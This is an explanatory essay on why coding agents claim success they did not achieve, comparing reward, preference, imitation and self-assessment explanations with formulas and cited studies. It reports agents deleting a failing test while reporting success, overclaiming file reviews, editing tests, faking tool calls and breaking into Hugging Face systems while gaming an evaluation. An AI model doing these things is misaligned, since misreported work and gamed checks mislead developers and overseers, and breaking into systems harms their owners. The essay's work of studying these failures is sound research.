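# Why coding agents claim success they did not achieve: the competing explanations and the evidence for each

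## What a false success claim is and how coding agents learn to write reports

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands. A developer gives it a task in ordinary language, and when it stops working it writes a final report, which is often the only account of the work that anybody reads. Sometimes the agent reports that the task is finished, that the tests pass or that it has read every file, when the record of its own commands shows otherwise. Several research groups have documented such false reports in real use and in controlled tests, but the cause is much less settled.

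In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) published one such session for Transluce, a research organisation that studies how AI systems behave. The agent's task was to update a project's integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. The project was dropping a feature called auto-commit, so the tests that relied on it had to be converted to manual commits. One test in the file `resume_test.go` was failing, and the agent deleted it. In its reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers, the agent wrote "There's one test that I removed" and noted that most of the core functionality was intact. Its message to the user opened with "Perfect!" and included the line "Integration Tests Converted ✅".

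### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs. The software around the model, known as the harness, combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a tool call, such as a shell command, or a message to the user. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request can take hundreds of tool calls. The loop ends when the model replies with a message.

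In Zhang's case, the deletion happened in the middle of this cycle and the false line entered at the end. The loop Bolin describes has no step that compares the closing message with the tool results. Any such message ends the run, whatever it contains. Bolin's example of a closing message, "I added the architecture.md you asked for", is a success claim.

The model writes this message as it writes everything else, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, from a prompt that already contains the tool results. The prompt therefore usually contains the evidence needed for an accurate report. In long runs, some details may be missing, because Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when the prompt grows past a threshold. If the user replies to a false report, the harness includes that report in the next prompt, and the agent carries on from its own claim.

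Researchers check reports against the transcript, the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results in a run. One of the two collections Zhang searched, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), is public. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log them, but only about 6,600 include the model's reasoning. Researchers therefore often don't have a line as revealing as "There's one test that I removed", and must get most of their evidence by comparing what an agent did with what it wrote.

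### What counts as a false success claim

A false success claim is a statement in an agent's report that it did or checked some work, or that the result works, when the record contradicts or does not support the statement. The word "false" is slightly loose because an unsupported claim can turn out to be true, for example when an agent writes "all tests pass" without running tests that would have passed.

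Researchers define false success claims differently. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) counts both contradicted and unsupported claims. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) counts a report as overclaiming only if evidence in the agent's own context contradicts it. Their rates therefore measure somewhat different things. Neither definition requires judging what the agent intended.

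Zhang's session could have ended in either of two related failures without a false success claim. If the agent had left the test in place and written that it was still failing, it would have failed at the task but reported the failure honestly. If it had deleted the test and told the user so, the report would have been true, though the shortcut would still have been a bad one. In training, where passing tests earns a score, that shortcut would be reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend. Reward hacking is about how an agent got its result, so an agent can do it and still report truthfully what it did.

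An agent can also do sound work and then give a false account of it. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent correctly created and committed four new to-do files, then reported that the pending list had grown from 6 to 14, although the directory held 10.

Omissions are harder to classify. If the agent had listed the tests it converted but not the one it deleted, each sentence might have been accurate and the user would still have been misled. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review sets of files, then sorted the reports on incomplete reviews into explicit overclaims, omissions and admissions. They call both overclaims and omissions "misleading" but also count them separately. Separate counts seem right because an explicit claim can be checked against the record, while an omission depends on what the reader would have expected to hear. Zhang's case contains both an omission, the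 unreported deletion, and an explicit claim, the tick beside the finished phase.

Lying also requires knowing that the claim is false. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) avoids this issue by defining deception as a user-facing response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, whether or not the model knows it does. The deleted test is about as close as a transcript gets to evidence of knowledge, because the model's reasoning mentions the removed test shortly before the report omits it. But the same reasoning plays down the loss, so the report could also be read as a careless summary of work the model had already judged good enough.

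*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, is based mostly on work with two Anthropic models. Greenblatt reports that the models often oversold their work, but reports no case of a model lying "directly, clearly, and in an obviously intentional way". When asked whether it had completed the full instructions, a model would typically admit right away that it had not. Greenblatt takes this as a hint that the model knew at some level, but leaves open whether that knowledge was available to it when it wrote the report.

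### Action claims and outcome claims

A false success claim can be about an action or an outcome. An action claim, such as "I ran the tests," concerns what the agent did, and anyone with the transcript can check it. An outcome claim, such as "the bug is fixed," concerns the result, and it may be false even if the agent reported every action truthfully.

Yang and colleagues give examples of both false action claims and false outcome claims. In the first example, an agent falsely reported adding a tooltip in seven places, including a button on a chart. For the chart, the record contained only an import of the tooltip component, not the code to display it. In the second, a user reported missing database tables. The agent did add calls to set up the tables, but it falsely claimed that this "ensures tables exist" before other code needs them. The setup routine discarded every SQL command it received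 because each began with a comment, and the user got the same errors after restarting the server. Most of Yang and colleagues' collection consisted of claims of this broad type, which overstate what the work achieved.

Much of the argument about causes depends on this difference. An agent that wrongly believes its fix works has made a mistake that people also make. When an agent claims to have run a command it never ran, that is harder to explain as a mistake, because the transcript shows which commands it ran and is in its prompt unless the harness has compacted it. Theories on which agents merely misjudge their success therefore have difficulty explaining false action claims.

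The distinction is not always clear. "The tests pass" usually implies both that the agent ran them and that the code is sound. Agents also make some outcome claims on evidence they could see was weak. In Yang and colleagues' collection, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a mock client, a stand-in for the real services, and told the user that it should start normally. It hung on the next try. The agent could not have known that it would hang, but could see from the transcript that the test had never touched the real services.

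### How training shapes the final report

A model learns how to report its work over several stages of training, and each could teach it to overstate. The order varies between developers, but *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the technical report on a compact model, gives a fairly typical one: pretraining, fine-tuning on demonstrations, training on human preferences, then reinforcement learning on reasoning and on agent tasks.

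In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text and code, much of it from the public internet. This material includes many descriptions people wrote of work they had finished, such as commit messages.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses the same kind of prediction on a narrower diet. The developer collects recorded agent runs and trains the model to reproduce the assistant's part of them. In *NeoHorse-1* (2026) the training targets are the assistant's responses within a user's turn, with earlier exchanges kept as context. The usual loss, which training tries to make small, is

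$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t \in A} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the whole run written out as tokens, $A$ is the set of positions the assistant wrote, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives each token after seeing everything before it. The closing report falls inside $A$ whenever the developer keeps it as a target. Nothing in the formula asks whether the report is true; the loss falls as the model gets better at writing what the demonstration contained.

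The choice of demonstrations therefore matters. They often come from another model. *ExecCritic* (2026), for example, first trains its test-writing agent on 5,000 runs by a teacher model, and the agent could learn the teacher's reporting habits along with its skills. Developers also filter the demonstrations. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) removes runs in which the agent ignored observations or delivered incomplete work. This is sensible quality control, but it probably also removes many of the runs in which an honest report would have admitted failure.

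In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and a preference model learns to predict which they would choose. The developer then adjusts the agent's model towards answers that score well. A false answer can score well, particularly when the people or the model judging it see only the final message.

Reinforcement learning on agent tasks lets the model attempt a task many times and strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. The score comes from a grader, which may be a test suite, another language model or a person. When a program computes the score, typically from whether tests pass, it is a verifiable reward. *ExecCritic* uses a method called GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and training compares each attempt with the group's average:

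$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts, and $A_i$ is the resulting training signal, which makes the attempt more likely if positive and less likely if negative. If two attempts out of eight pass and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each passing attempt gets +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. In the standard form of the method, the same $A_i$ applies to every token the model wrote in the attempt, including the final report, even if the grader did not check the report.

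### Four explanations

According to the reward explanation, false success claims come from the last of these stages. A run that only looks successful can earn the same score as one that succeeds, so the agent learns to look successful, partly by writing confident reports.

According to the preference explanation, people and preference models rate good news above bad news, so the agent learns to deliver good news. This is sycophancy in the broad sense of saying what wins approval, whether or not the user has expressed a view for the agent to echo.

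According to the imitation explanation, models learn to make false success claims from pretraining and demonstrations. People mostly write up work when they have finished it, so models learn to end a run by reporting success, whether or not the run succeeded.

According to the self-assessment explanation, the agent often cannot tell whether it succeeded, so it reports a guess, which tends to be too optimistic. This can happen without any pressure to report good news.

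These explanations can easily combine. Demonstrations might teach the agent to produce the ticked checklist, reinforcement learning might strengthen the habit because it doesn't lower the score, and poor self-assessment might determine which tasks it appears on. OpenAI's system card suggests that models may learn some deception from deceptive text in pretraining and some from reinforcement learning, where tricking a fallible grader earns reward. Greenblatt attributes the problem mostly to poor grading of hard-to-check tasks, but describes the result, "apparent-success-seeking", as a jumble of habits that did well in training. Zhang's deleted test is compatible with the reward, preference and imitation explanations. It fits poor self-assessment worst, since the agent had just written down what it removed.

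To fix the problem, a developer has to guess its cause. Cleaner demonstrations will do little if reinforcement learning later rewards false success claims. Penalising those claims will not give an agent the means to check its work, and an agent that cannot tell success from failure may learn to hedge every report.

For GPT-5, OpenAI built coding tasks with obstacles the model could not overcome and rewarded honest admissions of failure, and the rate of deception in OpenAI's own tests fell. Smyth and colleagues later tested three GPT-5.6 models, released after that intervention, on long but feasible file reviews. In 48.4% of the runs where the models skipped files, they still claimed a complete review. This suggests that the training did not generalize very far. It may still have worked for the impossible tasks it targeted, because admitting that a task is impossible is a different skill from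 admitting that one stopped early.

Confession training has a different limit, because it can work only when the model knows it did something wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a model trained to state, after its answer, whether it had failed to follow its instructions. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the same research, repeats the researchers' caveat that models will not confess to behaviour they do not know is wrong. If faulty self-assessment is the main cause of false success claims, confession training would miss many of them.

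A remedy that targets the wrong thing could also make the behaviour harder to see. If a developer had penalised Zhang's agent for the sentence in its reasoning where it admitted removing a test, the easiest way for the agent to avoid the penalty would have been to leave out the sentence and still delete the test.

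## How rewards could teach an agent to claim success

Developers reward coding agents for passing tests, but that alone doesn't explain why the agents claim success they did not achieve. A test suite runs the code and doesn't check the final report, so if the tests alone decide the reward, training doesn't systematically push the agent towards any particular report, true or false. The reward explanation therefore needs another factor. The candidates are a grader that reads the report, pressure to stop early, a single reward for the whole run, and generalisation from gaming the tests. Preference training needs no such addition, because people judge what the agent wrote.

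### Why test rewards alone do not shape the report

Split a run into two parts. Let $w$ be the work, meaning everything up to the last action that could affect the tests, and let $m$ be the report that follows. With the usual verifiable reward, as *F-GRPO* (2026) defines it, only the correctness of the final result counts. The reward is then a function of the work alone, $R(w)$. Training moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the average reward $J$, and this direction has two terms:

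$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(w)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[R(w)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(m \mid w)\big]$$

The first term changes how the agent works and the second changes what it reports. To evaluate the second, hold the work fixed and average over all the reports the model might write after it. $R(w)$ is the same for every one of them, so it comes outside the average and leaves

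$$\sum_m p_\theta(m \mid w)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(m \mid w) = \sum_m \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(m \mid w) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first step uses the fact that a probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability. The second uses the fact that the probabilities of all possible reports add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The term is zero for every $w$ and therefore zero on average. Lecture notes from Stanford state the identity, and OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of its introductory course on reinforcement learning, proves the general result that a reward received before an action adds nothing to that action's expected gradient.

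This seems to clash with how GRPO works, since a passing attempt gets a positive signal on every token, including those in the report. Suppose that after some piece of work the model claims success 90% of the time and admits doubt 10% of the time. Training on passing attempts will strengthen the claim nine times as often as the admission, but each time it strengthens the admission, it moves the log-odds nine times as far. The average push on the log-odds of claiming success is therefore proportional to $0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$. Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't change this, because that average doesn't depend on this report either. Any one batch is noisy, so the style of reports can still drift. This drift doesn't systematically favor false claims, but if one style displaces the others, it will most likely be the one that was already common.

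*EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case of a reward that ignores what the agent says. A coding agent had built a training environment in which another model had to deliver audio clips and report the delivery status accurately. In two recorded runs, the model tried to deliver the clips before it had permission, and the tool rejected the attempt. The model then apologised for the error in one run, but in the other it told the user that it had "prepared and delivered the bundle". Both runs later obtained permission, made the delivery and earned full reward, because the scoring program checked only the clips and the delivery receipt, not the conversation. Every recorded run in that environment earned full reward, so under GRPO no attempt beat its group's average and the model could learn nothing from them.

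The false claim in that case came in the middle of a run, so the derivation doesn't strictly cover it. A message in the middle can change what the user or the agent does next, and through that the reward. A more important limit is that the same parameters produce the work and the report. Even when the gradient on the report is zero, which means the reward does not select for false claims, the first term can still change the reports as a side effect.

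### Graders that read the report

Many tasks lack an adequate test suite, so developers often have a language model grade those runs. If the grader reads the agent's report, the report can affect the reward, and the derivation no longer applies. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI said that its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

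Suppose an agent has failed at a task and knows it. If it claims success, the grader wrongly accepts the run 30% of the time. If it admits failure, the grader accepts the run only 5% of the time. Accepted runs earn a reward of 1 and rejected runs earn 0, so the false claim earns 0.30 on average and the admission earns 0.05. Because the false claim earns six times as much on average, training would favor it, even though the grader is fairly good and catches 70% of false claims.

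The developer could pay an amount $a$ for an admission of failure when the grader rejects the run. Honesty then pays better once

$$0.05 + 0.95a > 0.30$$

which means that $a$ must exceed about 0.26. A better grader lowers this number. If it accepted only 10% of the false claims, $a$ would need to exceed only about 0.05.

Rewarding admissions of failure could teach the agent to give up on tasks it could have solved. Suppose that carrying on reduces the agent's expected reward by 0.1, perhaps through a penalty on long runs, and that a real solution earns 1. If stopping now is worth $v$, carrying on is better when the chance of solving the task, $p$, satisfies $p(1-v) > 0.1$. Without any reward for admissions, the best way to stop is to make a false claim, so $v$ is 0.30 and the agent gives up whenever its chance is below about 14%. With an admission reward $a$ of 0.27, $v$ is about 0.31 and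 the cutoff barely moves. With $a$ at 0.8, $v$ rises to 0.81, and the agent gives up on tasks that it would solve about half the time. A reward just above the threshold therefore mostly changes what the agent writes when it stops, while a much larger one also makes it stop sooner. OpenAI's training on impossible tasks avoids this problem within those tasks, because they have no solution to give up on.

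The percentages are invented, but wording clearly can affect the scores that graders of this kind give. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent that raised its score from a model judge through phrasing alone, while its precision at finding defects stayed the same. The judge had matched human labels 80% of the time on the small subset used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full suite. A developer who checks a grader on a few familiar cases could therefore badly underestimate how often it accepts a false claim. A grader can also err because the record it is given is inaccurate. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a logged summary can differ from what ran, and a reward computed from the summary can then credit work the agent never did.

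### Scoring that rewards guessing

The best-known version of this argument concerns factual questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make up facts partly because the usual tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined used this all-or-nothing scoring, including SWE-bench, where a model's change to a code base passes or fails according to the tests.

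Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $q$ then expects

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $q > t$. For a threshold of 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and for 0.9 it is 9 points.

The argument carries over to coding agents less directly than the mention of SWE-bench suggests. On a factual question, a model must either answer or say that it doesn't know, but a coding agent can submit its best attempt at a fix and also write in the report that it doubts the fix works. SWE-bench would give this agent the same score as one that submitted the same fix and claimed that it worked. Pass-or-fail tests therefore reward submitting a speculative fix, but they do not reward lying about it. The argument applies in full only where the grader marks an answer down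 for expressing doubt. Kalai and colleagues note that a language model grades several of the benchmarks and may sometimes score a bluff as correct, as in the example with the 30% acceptance rate.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, analyse training that can check one answer but not the other. In their setup, a model judges whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and it earns a reward of $r$ if the program does fail on it. If it answers "correct", it earns $b$ without any check, because tests can't prove that a program is correct. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$, while an honest attempt to find a failing input earns $r$ with probability $p$. In any GRPO group that contains both, training favours the honest attempt only if $pr > b$. For example, if $p = 0.7$ and $b = 0.5$, $r$ must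 be above about 0.71.

This comparison leaves out the programs that really are correct. There, "correct" is the right answer, and each time training strengthens it, the model becomes somewhat more likely to give it on buggy programs too. Bottman and Oblomkov add this pull as a term $\kappa$, so that a training step makes the model more honest when

$$\frac{\tilde p\, r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

where $\tilde p$ is the success rate weighted towards the programs on which the model still gives both answers. Both sides change during training. Checking the attempts makes the model better at them, which raises $\tilde p$, and $\kappa$ falls as the model settles its verdicts on correct programs. Honesty can therefore recover from a bad start if the attempts improve before the bluffs crowd them out.

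Something like $\kappa$ could affect final reports. A grader that reads reports is right to reward an agent for truthfully saying it solved a task. But if the model doesn't separate solved from unsolved tasks sharply enough, this reward also makes it more likely to claim success after a failure, even if the grader makes no mistakes. The spillover can also go the other way. If the reward for finding bugs is too high, the model starts to call correct programs buggy, as Bottman and Oblomkov saw in two small code models. Their analysis also covers "I don't know" on factual questions. If a model's success rate is $p$, and it gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, a penalty for wrong answers above $p/(1-p)$ teaches it to claim ignorance falsely. For a model that is right 70% of the time, that is about 2.3 points. The formula is the same as for Kalai and colleagues' penalty, with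 the model's actual success rate in place of the threshold.

### Early stopping, shared rewards and test-gaming

The agent can't fix anything after it writes the report, so the decision to stop affects the reward. The zero-gradient result therefore applies to the report's wording, but not its timing. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded finishing early. Training might have penalized length, or the software might have cut off runs that outgrew the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, and counted them as failures. As evidence, Greenblatt reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 often finished right before it would have run out of context.

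Pressure to stop explains unfinished work better than it explains false reports, since an agent can stop early and say so. But it can also lead to false reports when the agent has to claim success to end the run. Greenblatt once set up a harness that the agent could exit only by writing a fixed statement that it had thoroughly completed the task and the checklist, and the agent sometimes wrote the statement when it was false. Greenblatt was using a finished model, not training one. But if developers train agents in harnesses with a similar rule, or with a simulated user who sends the agent back to work whenever it admits the task is unfinished, the pressure to stop becomes pressure to claim success.

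A single reward for the whole run is the weakest explanation on its own. *Policy Gradients*, a set of Stanford course notes, says that the same reward may go to many unrelated earlier actions. An agent that fixes nine bugs and falsely claims to have fixed a tenth may still score well, and training then reinforces the false claim along with the nine fixes. But it would have reinforced an honest statement about the tenth bug just as much. Smyth and colleagues accept that a single reward does not inherently favour overclaiming. However, nothing corrects a false claim in an otherwise good run, so anything else that favours such claims can have more effect.

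The last possible explanation is that agents learn to game the tests and the habit spreads to their reports. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports that before the developers added defences, agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases and looked through the project's version history, where they might find the answer, in 4.6% to 20.5%. But an agent can game the tests and still report truthfully, so test-gaming would lead to false claims only if the agent learned something broader than the trick itself, such as making the work look good to whoever checks it.

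Training one behavior can also change others. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes how a model trained to produce safe-looking answers may start to make its reasoning look safe too, even though the reward was never applied to the reasoning. Greenblatt thinks transfer of this general kind, from gaming in training to ordinary use, is probably the main cause. It is also the hardest explanation to test by reading a developer's reward code, because the code may not mention reports.

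### Preference models and what raters miss

In the standard Bradley-Terry form, a preference model gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, and the difference between two scores sets the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of about 1.4 gives 80%.

Imagine raters comparing two reports on the same failed piece of work, one that falsely claims success and one that admits the failure. Raters who miss the falsehood prefer the false claim 80% of the time, as it appears to describe better work. Raters who catch it prefer it only 10% of the time. If a fraction $c$ of raters catch it, the false claim wins overall when

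$$0.8(1-c) + 0.1c > 0.5$$

which holds as long as $c$ is below about 43%. If 20% of raters catch the falsehood, it wins 66% of the comparisons and the preference model learns to score it about 0.66 higher. Most of the raters in this example dislike being lied to. The careless ones simply outnumber the careful ones, and the preference model only learns from the total. Reinforcement learning can then turn a modest lead into a firm habit, since it keeps shifting the agent towards whichever report scores higher.

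Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give this problem a general form. They assume that the rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the run by how good it seems under that belief. If $G(s)$ is the true value of a run $s$, and $O(s)$ is what the rater observes, then the training process learns to reward

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

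where $B$ is the rater's belief about which runs could have produced that observation. An agent trained in this way maximises how good its work looks to the rater. Lang and colleagues prove that if the best policy under $G_{\text{obs}}$ is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy is not best under $G_{\text{obs}}$, then the learned policy must fail in at least one of two ways. One is "deceptive inflation", where it makes raters overestimate its work more than the optimal policy would. The other is "overjustification", where it sacrifices real value to stop them from underestimating it. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.

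"When Your AIs Deceive You" gives an example of deceptive inflation that is close to coding work. An agent has to install two pieces of software, and the rater sees only a log. The agent can run the second installation with its error messages switched off. If the installation succeeds, the log shows the success as usual, and if it fails, the log shows nothing. A rater who sees nothing might suspect a hidden failure or think the agent never tried. If the rater isn't suspicious enough, the agent learns to hide the errors. In a second example, the rater is too suspicious when the log shows nothing, and the agent learns to produce long logs that nobody wants to prove that it did the work.

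This theory doesn't quite cover false reports. Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater observes depends on the state of the computer and not on what the agent says about it, and they explicitly leave out agents that tell people how things went. Letting the agent write its own evidence probably makes the problem worse, because a false sentence is much easier to produce than a doctored log. But raters who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it would discount its claims by the right amount, and the problem would disappear. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it suggests that telling raters how often agents overclaim could reduce the reward for doing it.

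Raters may also like confidence for its own sake. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that preference models learn from people to favor confident, fluent answers over hedged ones. Such a model would give a lower score even to an accurate report of success if it added that one case remains untested.

All of this is sycophancy only in the broad sense of seeking approval, while the usual evidence concerns the narrow sense of agreeing with the user's views. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises the finding that raters prefer answers that agree with them. Smyth and colleagues distinguish overclaiming from this narrow kind of sycophancy, since their prompts gave the models no view to echo. An agent that seeks approval would report success to a neutral user and perhaps to a doubtful one, whereas a narrowly sycophantic agent would agree with a user who wrote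 "I bet this is still broken". Some of Greenblatt's observations look like the narrow kind. The models made excuses when an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, but responded much more readily when a human user even hinted at it. Narrow sycophancy can't explain why the models claimed success before any such hint.

### What the agent might have learned

These incentives could affect the model in different ways. Greenblatt proposes apparent-success-seeking, in which the model learns the habits that scored well in training along with a fairly general tendency to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of doing well or being honest. In one example, Opus 4.5 had to convert a code base to asynchronous operation, in which a program can do other things while it waits. The model added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed trivially.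 Its report called this an "additive approach". Greenblatt suggests that training may have punished both altering tests and failing them, and this half-finished conversion avoided both.

Greenblatt guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail and not mentioning the omission. Greenblatt acknowledges that the essay is guesswork. Greenblatt's use of the models was unusually demanding, and Greenblatt is unsure how much of the behaviour would remain if developers perfected the incentives in their current training tasks. Some of the examples could instead come from a model misunderstanding a hard task.

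Smyth and colleagues offer two accounts of how an agent could learn to claim success it did not achieve. In specification gaming, the reward itself is wrong. The grader can't distinguish finished work from work that only looks finished, so the agent learns to produce work that looks finished because it takes less effort. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right on every training task but fits more than one goal, so the agent may learn the wrong one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that earned the reward. A coding agent trained only on tasks short enough to finish could similarly learn to end every run by reporting completion, and its reports would become false when it was given a task too long to finish.

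The two problems need different fixes from a developer. Specification gaming requires a better grader. Under goal misgeneralization, the grader was already good enough, but the training set needs tasks the agent is likely not to complete, so that an honest report differs from a claim of completion. The $\kappa$ term in Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis suggests that both problems can happen at once, with the bluff reinforced by undeserved rewards on some tasks and deserved rewards on others.

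Højmark and colleagues study a third possibility, reward-seeking, in which the model represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This requires more of the model than the other accounts do, since a model can learn a rewarded habit of writing positive reports without any concept of a grader. A model with only that habit would keep it even if it came to believe that graders reward candour, whereas a reward-seeker would change its reports. Højmark and colleagues found that the sensitivity of OpenAI's o3 to such beliefs tended to grow during reinforcement learning.

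### What each version predicts

| Version | Where false claims should be most common | When they should increase in training | If the grader could see the whole transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader reads the report | Tasks where the grader is easiest to fool | Reinforcement learning on model-graded tasks | Fewer false action claims, with less effect on outcome claims |
| Pressure to stop early | Long tasks, including ones that are easy to check | Reinforcement learning with limits or penalties on length | Little change unless the grader also marks down unfinished work |
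| Generalisation from test-gaming | Many kinds of task, including ones without tests | After the agent starts gaming tests | Fewer, if the grader catches the gaming |
| Preference model | Reports whose errors raters tend to miss | Preference training, possibly before any work with tools | Fewer, if raters actually read it |
| Goal misgeneralization | Tasks longer or harder than those in training | Whenever the agent trains mostly on tasks it completes | Little change, since the grader was already right |

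Almost every version of the reward explanation predicts more false claims on difficult tasks, so counting false claims can't distinguish between the versions. Agents also fail more often on difficult tasks, which gives them more failures to misreport. A more useful test would compare failed runs on tasks of similar difficulty, based on whether the training grader could check the task well.

How hard a task is to check also depends on what the grader sees. A transcript is more reliable for checking claims about actions than claims about outcomes, so a grader who sees the full transcript should reduce false claims about actions more, provided that the agent can't alter the record. That condition can fail. Smyth and colleagues cite a review by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The review covers an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face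 while trying to game an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls.

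## How false claims could arise without being rewarded

An agent could also make false success claims that no grader ever rewarded. It might copy them from the text it trained on (the imitation explanation) or believe them (the self-assessment explanation). Both explanations could hold even if the developer's graders never made a mistake.

### What people write when they finish

Much of the text from which a model could learn to write success reports is in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base. Each pull request includes a description of the change, which the project's maintainers can merge or reject. People rarely open one to report a failed attempt. Most failed attempts stay on the programmer's computer and leave no text for a model to learn from.

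Developers then narrow the selection further. Many coding models go through mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses large amounts of specialised data. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's recipe, which includes 12.1 million merged pull requests. Such data makes up about 41% of the mix. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) also keeps only merged pull requests and discards those that were abandoned, replaced or still under review.

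This filter probably matters less than what developers choose to submit. According to *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), projects accepted 91.0% of the human-written pull requests in its sample, and *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) reports a merge rate of 78.9% in a larger sample of 199,343. Most pull requests would therefore pass the filter, and even the rejected ones usually describe work that the developer thought was finished.

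Merged code hasn't always been checked, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that someone other than the author had approved only 53% of the human pull requests it compared with agents' work. In one project, Airbyte, other people approved 17 of 162, and their authors merged 136 of the remaining 145. Some of these pull requests' descriptions probably claim success falsely, and a model trained on them would learn from those claims along with the true ones.

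The training data also tends to leave out evidence of whether a change worked. Singhal and colleagues note that pull request data "lacks the environment's response", so a model reads the description and the code but not the test output. They add build logs to compensate, but the logs are only 1.2% of the mix. In *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a language model rewrote terse commit messages such as "fix" into fuller accounts of what each commit accomplished. This made the reports more detailed but added no test results. A model can't learn from such text that a report should depend on how the tests went.

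Suppose that 95% of write-ups announce success, and that an agent copies this rate whatever happened in its run. If it solves 35% of its tasks, it fails at 65% and claims success after 95% of those failures:

$$0.65 \times 0.95 \approx 0.62$$

About 62% of the agent's runs end in a false claim. If the agent improves and solves 90% of its tasks, that figure drops to 9.5%, even though the agent still claims success after 95% of its failures. The share of failed runs that end in a success claim is therefore a better measure of its reporting habit.

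The "whatever happened" assumption is extreme. The internet is also full of bug reports, requests for help and logs of failed builds, so a pretrained model has seen many accounts of failure and could continue a transcript full of failing tests by reporting failure. Suppose the transcript shows a clear failure in half of the failed runs, and that this lowers the rate of success claims in that half from 95% to 40%. Even then, 44% of all runs would still end in a false claim of success.

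### Demonstrations chosen because they worked

Fine-tuning on demonstrations raises the same problem more acutely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from training models, says the model picks up "the format, the phrasing, the shape of a good answer". The model can learn anything a developer can demonstrate, but not what a developer can only judge. A developer can easily demonstrate the form of a completion report, but has to judge whether a particular run deserves one.

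A teacher model that solves 35% of its tasks and always reports honestly would produce 35% success reports and 65% admissions of failure. A student trained on all of these runs could learn to connect the report with the test results. If the developer keeps only the runs that passed, every remaining report is a success report, and the rules "report what the tests showed" and "report success" fit the data equally well. This is goal misgeneralization again, but without any reward. The student may then fall back on habits from pretraining, where success reports were already common.

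Developers do filter this way. *daVinci-Dev* notes that usually only correct runs can be used in training, and its own fine-tuning data consists of about 18,500 runs that passed every test. Its mid-training also included about 55,500 failing runs, with the passing runs repeated three times so that the model saw both kinds equally often. Whether this helps honesty depends on how the failing runs end. If the teacher ended some of them by claiming success, the student is trained on false claims. A developer who wants honest reports would have to keep the failing runs and also check what the teacher wrote about them.

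Singhal and colleagues follow the usual practice of training only on what the agent wrote, because also training on tool outputs lowered the model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified from 37.8% to 27.5%. The model still reads the outputs, so it can learn to use them. But these runs train it to write that the tests pass without training it to predict what the tests will print.

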